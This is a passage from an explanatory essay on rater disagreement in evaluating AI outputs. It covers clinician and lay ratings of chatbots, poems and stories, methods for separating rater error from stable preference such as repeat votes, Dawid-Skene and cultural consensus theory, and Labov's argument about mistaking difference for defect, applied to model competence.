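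- The clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, which gave them more context than a single reply.
- The chatbots' behaviour varied widely. The clinicians gave 31% of ratings as "best practice" and 24% as "high potential for harm".

Two equally careful groups of raters can show different levels of agreement if the outputs they rate vary in quality by different amounts. Suppose differences between raters contribute a variance of 0.5. If the outputs are similar in quality, with a variance of 0.2, the ICC is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If the outputs vary more, with a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

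Some of the 0.77 also comes from differences between the five dimensions. Clinicians found serious potential for harm in more than half of their ratings on whether the chatbot checked the user's risk, but in fewer than 1% of their ratings on whether it was supportive. Raters who knew only these patterns would agree more often than expected by chance. The psychiatrists' pooled figure is raised in a similar way, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the studies.

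When two VERA-MH clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (63 of 229 disagreements). The rubric makes such splits easy to produce because the worst problem on a dimension determines its rating. Two clinicians who agree about everything except one serious item can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Using the same form, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at an alpha of 0.81. This suggests that much of the clinical judgment went into writing the form, and that filling it in requires less. High agreement shows that clinicians can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rules protect users. Neither study asked lay people to rate the same conversations, so neither shows whether experts agree with each other more than lay raters do. With a form this specific, lay raters might agree almost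 as much as experts do.

### Criteria that experts don't state

Developers could try to capture experts' judgment by asking them for their criteria. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine specialists in language technology and IT. The experts scored AI-written business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later described their backgrounds, explained how they assigned scores and gave reasons for their scores on several examples.

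The researchers then adjusted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. With only a few examples and the expert's background, the model matched the exact score about 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered average accuracy by about three percentage points. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also acknowledge that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalizations. The model or the method could also be at fault. Lin and colleagues used an editing technique designed mainly to change facts in a model, and an 8-billion-parameter model may make poor use of a long description. Giving the same criteria to a much stronger model, or to another expert, would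 better test whether the criteria leave something out.

Prediction accuracy varied widely by quality, averaging 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a reader can learn about each quality from the proposal itself. Market size doesn't fit that explanation well, because accuracy was 34% even though judging it seems to require outside knowledge.

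The experts also rescored some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. The paper doesn't report how many proposals they rescored, and its percentages would fit as few as eight scores. Even so, the result is a reminder that an expert's rating can be a constructed preference, especially when the question is how innovative an idea is.

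### Poems that readers preferred

In medicine, experts and lay people at least share the aim of helping the patient. In writing, they may want different things.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, with ChatGPT's imitations. The participants, most of whom seldom read poetry, could not reliably tell which poems were written by humans, and they rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

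The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in an essay, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. In his view, the ratings show what inexperienced readers like but do not make the AI poems good.

Both sides could be right, because enjoying a poem on a first reading is different from judging how well it is made. Typicality bias would also favour the AI poems if they used more familiar phrases. But Porter and Machery's explanation implies that some of the low scores for human poems were mistakes. Readers who take a difficult line for computer-generated nonsense have misread it, much as raters misread tweets in an unfamiliar dialect. Researchers could test this by explaining the difficult lines to some readers before they score the poems. If those readers rated the human poems higher than other readers did, misunderstanding would explain at least part of the preference for AI poems. If readers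 who understood the poems still preferred ChatGPT's, the difference would be one of taste.

### Stories and the author's name

In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not*, a larger study of short stories. Each participant read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the published version had 1,682 participants and six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant whether a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely.

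Participants rated the AI stories higher on both measures. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. The highest scores went to AI stories falsely labeled as human-written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

The comparison rests on only three stories of each kind, so the result is less general than the number of readers makes it look. If the AI and human stories on each theme were equally likely to win, the AI story would still win all three contests one time in eight. The result might also have been different with other human authors.

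The effect of the label is better established, because readers gave the same text different scores depending on the named author. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes another research project with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. People judged writing more harshly when they believed that AI had produced it, and still did so when told that a person had used AI as a tool. The effect extends beyond stories. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they were attributed to a "famous 20th-century poet" than to "a computer program".

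If the task is to rate the quality of the text, marking it down because of the author's name is a bias. But a reader may also value a story as something another person wanted to tell them, and then who wrote it matters apart from the quality of the text. Readers can still suspect that a machine wrote a text when the author is hidden. The poetry readers apparently relied on their own mistaken theory of what a machine would write.

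Knowing literature may not help people detect AI writing. In follow-up studies with 905 participants, Sears and Weisberg found that people did no better than chance at telling human stories from AI ones. Participants who reported more experience with AI did better, but those who reported more knowledge of fiction did not. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* compares this with a dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers and a detection tool flagged three of the five winning entries as AI-generated, but the publisher's own check was inconclusive. If the suspicions were correct, experienced judges also liked AI-written stories.

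### Readers with some training

Students of literature and psychology have also disagreed about AI stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers selected seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments out of 70 applicants, partly for their experience in reviewing short stories. The students compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason before answering and one from a model without that training. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then overall.

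Any two students agreed on the overall winner 51.9% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Alpha averaged 0.070 across all six questions. The researchers argue that the students disagreed because they weighed the qualities differently, not because they were careless. Some relied more on how engaging a story was, while others gave weight to several qualities at once.

Some limited evidence supports that explanation. For six of the seven students, answers about at least one quality matched their overall choices well, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.83. But the students answered all six questions about a pair together, so someone who picked a favourite almost at random could then have favoured the same story on the other questions. Asking the students to judge the same pairs again a month later would show whether their preferences lasted.

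The researchers also mention three pairs on which all seven students agreed. If every vote on one question were a coin flip, each pair would have a 1 in 64 chance of a unanimous result, so about one unanimous result would be expected among 60 pairs. Three or more would occur about 7% of the time. The unanimous votes are therefore only weak evidence that the students shared a standard.

The low agreement may mean that the stories in each pair were about equally good, since readers who can tell a weak story from a strong one may have little reason to agree about two competent ones. In Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues' *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), which introduced the five qualities, readers judged a mix of Reddit stories and stories from AI models of very different ability. The average of five readers' scores had an ICC of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for the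 2026 students.

An AI rater's choices did not reflect this uncertainty. Its scores had matched readers' average scores fairly well on the older stories, but on the new ones it chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while the students gave those stories only 55.2% of their votes.

### When expertise should count for more

An expert's rating should outweigh a popular one when it depends on a fact that lay raters don't know. For example, lay raters may favor an answer because it is clear and friendly, while a pharmacist knows that it recommends a dangerous dose. Ideally, the expert can identify the error and someone else can confirm it, because experts can be wrong as a group and an independent check sometimes reveals this.

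The psychiatrists' disagreements were partly of this kind. Users' behaviour could show better than a panel of doctors whether a cold reply makes people close the chat. Clinical knowledge helps predict what a missing disclaimer might lead to. But it can't settle how much risk of overreliance is worth accepting to keep a lonely person talking, and patients have as much claim to an opinion on that as psychiatrists do.

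Popularity deserves more weight when writing is meant to please a particular reader. Someone who wants a birthday verse for an aunt can judge it better than a literary critic can, and if both understand the verse, the critic's dislike reflects a different taste.

But the critic may recognize that a poem is banal because it resembles many others, while a person who rarely reads poetry has little to compare it with. A rating of one poem can't capture this repetition. A chatbot that writes for millions of people will produce similar poems again and again, and a reader who enjoys the first may be tired of them by the twentieth. By then, their opinion could be much closer to the critic's.

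## How can rater error be told from real difference?

If 100 raters split 70/30 between answers A and B, each rater might pick A seven times in ten, or 70 might always pick A and 30 always pick B. A reward model learns the same thing in both cases. But in the first, the votes for B are little more than chance, and a developer loses little by ignoring them. In the second, ignoring them means disregarding 30 people who consistently prefer B.

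Suppose 70 of 100 people pick output A over output B. Each person might have a mild lean, picking A 70% of the time, or 70 people might always pick A and 30 always pick B. Asking each person once can't distinguish these cases, but asking twice can. People with a mild lean would change their choice 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while people with fixed preferences never would. A third possibility is that 40 people always pick A and the other 60 have no preference but have to choose, so they split evenly.

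| What the raters are like | Votes for A | Different raters disagree | Same rater reverses | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pick A 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% guess | 70% | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a simple rule for such data:

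stable disagreement = how often different raters disagree - how often one rater disagrees with themselves

In the table, the stable part is 0, 42 and 12 percentage points for the three groups. Repeats alone would not show that most people in the third group have no preference, because a group in which everyone had some preference could also reverse 30% of the time. The form therefore also has to offer "no preference". With repeats and "no preference" answers, a developer can decide whether to follow the majority, give different people different answers, or find out more first.

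This takes a lot of data for any one comparison. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 single votes per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes with an option to abstain. Real projects rarely have more than five votes per comparison. But the rule also holds for averages, so a developer could repeat a few votes on each of several thousand comparisons and estimate how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset is stable.

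The developer must also record who gave each rating. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a 2025 paper, proves that without information about the raters, a broad class of statistical methods cannot recover how much people's preferences vary.

Stable disagreement can still include mistakes. A rater who believes something false will probably give the same wrong answer every time. Raters who remember their first answer may also repeat it to stay consistent, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

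### How many raters per item?

Small panels often hide a split completely. If 70% of votes go to A and the rest to B, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 37% of the time, and a majority of them will choose B 22% of the time. A majority will choose B 16% of the time with five raters and about 8% of the time with 11.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology of how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. The researchers simulated two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the combinations of items and raters that reliably showed the difference. The simulations used real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets.

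Pandita, Korn and colleagues found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and that reliable results often required more than ten. In their full paper, *Forest vs Tree* (2026), a total of about 1,000 ratings or fewer was still enough on every dataset for at least one way of scoring the models.

If a developer only wants to know whether a model matches the majority's verdict, it is generally better to spend the budget on more items than on more raters. Finding out whether the model reflects the whole range of opinion requires many raters for each item.

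These estimates treated every rating as independent, so one strict person who judged many items could count as many strict people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by tracking each rater across items. On the DICES safety conversations, one measure of how closely a model matched the spread of human opinion worked best with 100 raters per item after the correction, up from 40 before it.

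On a dataset of social media comments, the correction raised the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority verdict from 500 to 2,500, but a single rater per comment was still the best choice.

Both results come from simulations in which the worse model had 30% of its responses randomly changed, so smaller differences would take more data to detect. With 100 raters per conversation, the budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect a difference on those ten, but it is a poor sample of what people ask a chatbot.

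Using more raters gives a better estimate of how much they disagree. To find out why they disagree, researchers have to look at what they disagreed about or ask them for their reasons.

### Causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements by reading the answers that divided people. They used MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer. They left out pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

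The researchers developed ten categories from 100 disagreements in each dataset. A disagreement could belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading of an unclear request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
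| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model was able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or invented facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. One answer took 356 words and listed factors to consider, while the other took 53 and said that it depended on the person. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's strengths in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

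Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The examples make this plausible, but the method cannot establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Two answers may differ in length while the raters disagree for another reason, or because one rater was not paying attention. The categories also leave some room for judgment. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

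The last category is the closest to rater error, but it also includes real differences in judgment. One rater may have made a mistake by missing a false statement that another noticed, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered.

Standard reward models don't distinguish answers that raters dispute from answers that most raters prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the majority verdicts in MultiPref. It gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters had largely agreed, and 80% when they had disagreed. Training on every individual vote lowered both figures to about 66%, but the model still did not separate the two kinds of comparison. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, did better.

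### Asking raters for reasons

A developer can also ask raters why they chose an answer, and later ask whether the reason still makes sense to them. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach by having raters read a short text and a statement, then decide whether the text made the statement true, made it false or left it open.

The study had two rounds:

1. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item more than one label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
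2. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one supported its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it. Some errors were obvious slips. For a text about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator had marked a statement as true because "the speaker does not understand", although the text had no speaker. All four annotators rejected that explanation, including the one who had written it.

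Another text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and four annotators judged the statement that preprints could cost as much as $5. Two said the text left this open, because it gave only the lowest price. One said the statement was true and one said it was false, but both later rejected their own explanations. The study therefore counted "false" as an error, even though two of the four still accepted the explanation for it.

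Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations, and a majority of their colleagues accepted 82.8%. Of the 878 distinct labels the items received, 129 (14.7%) counted as errors. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that their own annotators had rejected, and 0.69 when they kept only labels that colleagues accepted.

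The rise to 0.69 is weak evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because removing labels that most people reject will increase agreement whether those labels are mistakes or minority views. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, since people were giving up their own labels. But they had just read other people's explanations, and some may have given up a defensible label because they saw that no one else shared it.

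People also defend mistakes. Annotators or their colleagues rejected 153 explanations for the label "left open", and only the colleagues objected to 92 of them (60%). Some of those annotators may have had a sound minority reading and others may have been unable to see a flaw in their own reasoning, but the method counts both as legitimate differences. In Wu's experiment, people readily gave reasons for choices they had never made, so a rater's willingness to defend a label is limited evidence that it was right.

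Colleagues' judgments are still useful for finding errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how few approvals they had received from colleagues. The 100 labels with the fewest approvals included 47 that the annotators who gave them had themselves rejected. A random 100 would have contained about 15. Ranking the labels by votes from 100 crowdworkers on the same items found 35, so three trained colleagues who had read the explanations did better than a much larger group who had only given labels.

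GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, found 46 when it judged the explanations. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether AI models can also write the explanations they use to look for errors.

The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first, so it increased the labour by more than half. A developer collecting chatbot ratings could save money by asking for explanations only on pairs the raters disagreed about.

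### Estimating error from the ratings alone

Statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy without asking them for reasons or knowing the right answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that begins by treating the majority's answer as correct. It then calculates how often each rater departs from those answers, gives more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and works out the answers again. These steps repeat until the results settle.

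For example, suppose one rater with an estimated accuracy of 90% picks A, and two with accuracies of 60% pick B. If both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, then

odds that A is correct = (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

A therefore has an 80% chance of being correct, although it lost the vote. A later method called GLAD also accounts for some items being harder than others.

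Such methods suit questions with a single right answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. They can give badly wrong results for preferences. A rater whose taste differs from the majority's on nine items in ten would get an accuracy of 10%. The formula would then count that person's vote for B as strong evidence for A.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to check whether the assumption of a single right answer is reasonable. They divide each rating into four parts:

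observed label = true label + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary noise

Item difficulty covers whatever makes an item hard for everyone. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", a reader may wonder whether the bird or the cage can talk. Rater tendency covers lasting differences between people, such as strictness or medical knowledge. Momentary noise covers tiredness and distraction. For example, someone may know that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but accidentally mark the claim false. Because labels are categories rather than numbers, the researchers apply the sum of these three to the odds of giving the correct label.

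This formula assumes one true label for each item. In a second version, each rater has their own true label, which combines a shared meaning with a stable personal difference. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another may never find it offensive. Neither has made an error as long as each still agrees with their own rating later.

Chew and colleagues applied both versions to the VariErr data. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations.

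When an error was defined as a label that the annotator later rejected, the number of errors varied little between items but a great deal between annotators. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting their own label. Annotators had 32% lower odds of rejecting their own labels on ambiguous items (95% interval 8% to 50%).

Chew and colleagues take this to mean that annotators had coherent personal readings of the ambiguous texts. It could also mean that a mistake is easier to defend when a text is unclear. Their estimate of how much people differ rests on only four annotators, some of whom may have been more self-critical than others.

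### One shared truth or several?

To test whether there is one shared truth or several individual ones, Chew and colleagues examined who accepted whose explanations. If there is one, acceptance should depend mostly on the item, because some items confuse everyone. If there are several, it should depend more on the people involved, and certain pairs should consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning.

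| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| The person judging the explanation | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The pairing of judge and author | 0.23 | 10% |
| The author of the explanation | 0.02 | 1% |

The researchers conclude that individual truths describe the task better, though their results look more mixed. Judges account for the most variation, but a judge who rejects everyone's explanations more often may just be stricter. The pairings are the most direct evidence of different readings, and they account for about a quarter as much variance as the items do.

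Even the variation between pairings may overstate those differences, because in four of the 16 pairings, annotators judged their own explanations. If people tend to approve of their own writing, this would look like a special understanding between author and judge. Repeating the analysis without those four pairings would show how much of the effect remains.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree for poor reasons, such as taking the same shortcut. Two groups may also disagree because one consists of specialists and the other of novices, and the statistics would look the same as if their views were equally valid.

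### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they study a culture from outside. They don't know the answers to their questions or which informants are knowledgeable. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a method for estimating both at once. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare it to working out the answer key to a test while marking the students.

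The method assumes that people who know a subject agree with one another. If researchers asked people about the rules of tennis, players would mostly give the same answers, while people who had never played would guess in different ways. Someone who often agrees with the others therefore probably knows the subject.

Romney and colleagues make three assumptions. The same set of correct answers applies to everyone, people answer independently, and all the questions are equally hard. Each person has a competence D, which is the probability that they know an answer instead of guessing it. If a question has L possible answers, then

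chance of a correct answer = D + (1 - D)/L

Someone with a competence of 0.7 would get 76% of five-option questions right, including the ones they guessed. Two people give matching answers whenever both know the answer, and sometimes by chance otherwise. From this it follows that

chance that two people match = D1 × D2 + (1 - D1 × D2)/L

Suppose six raters each choose between A and B on many pairs, and any two raters agree on 80% of them. With two options, the product of any two raters' competences is 0.6, so each rater has a competence of √0.6, or about 0.77. If raters choose A and B equally often, the correlation between any two raters' answers is also 0.6.

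Researchers test whether one answer key is enough by putting these correlations in a table with a row and a column for each rater, then calculating the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern in the raters' answers can be explained by a single underlying set of answers. For six raters, the eigenvalues add up to 6.

- If all six raters correlate at 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. The others are 1 - 0.6 = 0.4. One set of answers explains most of the pattern, which suggests a single consensus.
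- If the raters form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.6 inside each group and 0 between them, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. This suggests two sets of answers, each shared by three people.

As a rule of thumb, researchers often accept a single consensus if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second largest. When data fail this test, Romney and colleagues conclude that the people don't share knowledge of the subject, the subject has no culturally shared answers, or something else has gone wrong.

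"Competence" here means closeness to the consensus. That fairly measures how well someone knows their own culture's names for plants, because common usage decides what is correct. It can fail badly when the majority is wrong. Suppose five of the six raters are lay people whose choices correlate at 0.6 with one another, and the sixth is a pharmacist whose choices are unrelated to theirs because she notices dangerous doses. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the second is 1. The data pass the test for a single consensus, and the pharmacist gets a competence of zero, the same as someone who guesses would get.

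With two pharmacists who agreed with each other, the largest eigenvalues would be 2.8 and 1.6, and the test would show that one answer key wasn't enough. Recruiting at least a few people of each relevant background therefore makes an informed minority much easier to notice. Someone would still have to check the doses to find out which group was right, because the test could not show that.

Later versions of the theory allow for several groups, each with its own answer key, and estimate which group each person belongs to. Gürkan and Suchow describe a version that also accounts for people who use only the ends of a rating scale or tend to choose high numbers. This could help separate differences in values from differences in how groups use a scale. Their own extension uses AI representations of words and images to predict each group's opinion of items that nobody has rated. They tested it on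 subjects including perceptions of risk, leadership and humour.

### Do AI models share the human consensus?

Researchers can apply the same theory to AI models by treating them as survey respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, gave ten models questions from the World Values Survey and asked them to answer as people from ten countries would. They compared the models' answers with real survey responses in 12 areas, such as religion, corruption and migration. Five of the countries were ethnically fairly uniform, including Japan and Greece, and the other five were more diverse, including Malaysia and the United States.

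For each area, the researchers calculated how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one. They also compared agreement among the models with agreement among the people, measuring each by the share of the variation that a single set of answers could explain.

On religious values, the models' consensus matched the human consensus on every question in the diverse countries and on 80% of questions in the more uniform ones. But the models agreed with one another much more than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models again agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36% of questions in the diverse countries and 48% in the more uniform ones. On happiness in the more uniform countries, the models' consensus matched the human one on 36% of questions, and the models agreed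 with one another much less than people did.

A developer who used these models in place of human raters would therefore often see less disagreement than the population has. Some of that extra agreement is to be expected, because the design departs from the theory's assumption of independent answers. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model answered six versions of the prompt, with each answer counted as a separate respondent. A fairer test would use one response from each of many unrelated models.

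Some models had higher competence scores than the human respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this doesn't mean the models understood the culture better. A model that always gives the most common answer will score higher than a person with ordinary, individual opinions.

### Inferring the rules that raters follow

Even with written guidelines, each rater follows a slightly different set of rules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to work out these rules from the ratings instead of asking for explanations, which are expensive to collect and not always reliable.

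The researchers first use an AI model to list features of each text, such as a mention of a weapon or a follow-up question from the chatbot. The features describe what the text contains, not whether it is harmful. They then fit a simple statistical model to find combinations of features that predict when a particular rater will call a text unsafe. The result is a short list of rules that they can compare with another rater's.

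They sort the differences into three kinds, each with its own remedy:

- In an *operational failure*, the rater has misunderstood the task, and the developer should improve the instructions or training.
- In *policy ambiguity*, the guidelines allow more than one reading, and the developer should clarify them.
- In *value pluralism*, raters understand the guidelines but disagree about what is harmful, and the developer has to decide how to take account of their views.

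To test the method, the researchers instructed one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed the difference. For ordinary AI raters, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of safety labels on held-out texts, depending on the rater, dataset and type of rule.

They then applied the method to the DICES raters who had all judged the same 350 conversations, and compared the raters' rules with rules based on safety experts' labels. Some raters had called a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. This was a clear mistake, however consistently they made it, because the instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot's reply.

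Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the guidelines did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. A third group objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to continue with a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues treat both disagreements as the result of ambiguities in the guidelines.

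The method also detected differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial raters considered this unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and raters with college degrees were more likely to object than those with less education.

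These group differences are less certain than the finding about misunderstood instructions. With 350 conversations and a long list of features, some combinations will match a group's ratings by chance. Rules unique to a group often applied to the conversations on which it disagreed with others, but rules learned from those same ratings would tend to fit them anyway. Testing the rules on new conversations would provide stronger evidence.

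It can also be hard to tell the three kinds apart using ratings alone, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values often overlap. A rater who calls a friendly reply to a racist remark unsafe may have mistakenly judged the remark instead of the reply, or may think that a friendly reply condones the remark. A developer could test this by showing the same rater a reply that refuses outright to engage with the remark. If the rater still answers "unsafe", they probably judged the user's words, but if they change their answer, they were probably objecting to the friendliness.

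## When is unexpected model behaviour competent?

Two raters can give the same answer different scores without either making a mistake. Similarly, a model output that nobody expected may be a failure, or it may do the job in an unfamiliar way. American psychologists had to make this kind of judgment about children in the 1960s, and some mistook differences for defects.

### A dialect that testers took for defective speech

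The educational psychologist Carl Bereiter worked with Black four-year-olds in Urbana, Illinois. He reported that they communicated in gestures, single words and poorly connected phrases such as "They mine", and he decided to treat them "as if the children had no language at all". In *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969), the linguist William Labov, who had studied the speech of young people in Harlem, accepted that the children had said what Bereiter reported but argued that Bereiter had misunderstood it.

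Part of his evidence was grammatical. Speakers of standard English can shorten "They are mine" to "They're mine". Speakers of the children's dialect, now usually called African American English, can also drop the verb and say "They mine", but only where standard English allows the short form. Standard English doesn't allow "That's what they're", and speakers of the dialect don't say "That's what they". Children who left out words at random would break this rule.

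The children also communicated successfully. Bereiter's programme corrected a child who answered "Where is the squirrel?" with "In the tree" instead of a full sentence. Almost everyone answers questions this way, and Labov pointed out that the short answer makes sense only if the child has understood the grammar of the question. An answer like "Squirrel the tree" would have suggested that the child had misunderstood.

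Children who said little in a test could talk fluently elsewhere. Clarence Robins, a Black interviewer raised in Harlem, asked eight-year-old Leon about fights, and Leon answered almost everything with "Nope". For the next interview, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and used rude words himself. This time the boys had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other. Labov concluded that Leon had kept quiet in the first interview to protect himself, because an adult could hold anything he said against him.

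Robins changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Labov describes a more precise experiment, on memory. Kpelle speakers in Liberia who had never been to school could recall only eight to ten of the 20 objects that Michael Cole and colleagues showed them. When the interviewer held each object over a chair, they recalled 17 or 18, as many as American participants. Labov admitted that nobody understood why the chairs helped.

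He didn't claim that every departure from standard English was equally good. In his view, "Me got juice" showed that a child had not yet learned when to use "I" and "me". He also accepted that children needed to learn some school skills, such as precise spelling and explaining what words mean.

Labov's claim that working-class speakers often argue better than middle-class ones has less support. He compared a 15-year-old who argued quickly and bluntly that heaven does not exist with a college-educated man who took 100 words to say that he believed in witchcraft. Labov thought listeners would think the man intelligent because of his educated style. Raters may be similarly swayed by impressive words, but Labov chose both speakers himself and acknowledged that he had no systematic figures.

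### Which parts of the argument apply to a model?

Consistent rules are weaker evidence of competence in a model than they were in the children. A dialect's rules are correct because a community of speakers shares them, and no such community shares a chatbot's habits. Consistency shows only that the behaviour isn't random. For example, a program that always rounds prices down when it should round them up follows a consistent rule but is wrong every time.

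Successful communication is a more directly applicable criterion, provided someone can say what the output was for. For example, a chatbot's oddly phrased answer succeeds if it leads the user to the file they asked about.

A change of setting is the easiest part to test, because researchers can reword a prompt and run it thousands of times. But Labov also had years of recordings of young people from the same neighbourhoods talking outside school, which gave him good reason to expect hidden ability. Researchers often have no comparable record for a new model, so they have to find out by experiment whether a failure comes from the test or the model.

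### Performance and competence

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), sets out how such experiments should work. It starts from the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in 1965. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

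Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student might do well without knowing the subject because they cheated, or do badly despite knowing it because they panicked. Millière and Rathkopf argue that psychologists studying people take both possibilities seriously, while AI researchers mostly consider the first. AI researchers are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without being competent, but they tend to treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

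Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a model by human standards without showing that those standards apply to it. They describe two forms:

- *Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when something else about the test may have caused it.
- *Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a model's success doesn't count if the model reached the answer differently from a person.

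Linguists have also used Chomsky's distinction to argue that language models capture only how people use language, not the knowledge behind it. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers that dismissal premature because carefully controlled experiments can test what a model has learned about grammar.

### Asking about grammar or reading the probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researcher can ask which sentence is more grammatical and have the model reply "1" or "2", or skip the question and calculate the probability the model gives each sentence. The two sentences are almost identical, so a higher probability for the correct one is reasonable evidence that the model has learned the rule.

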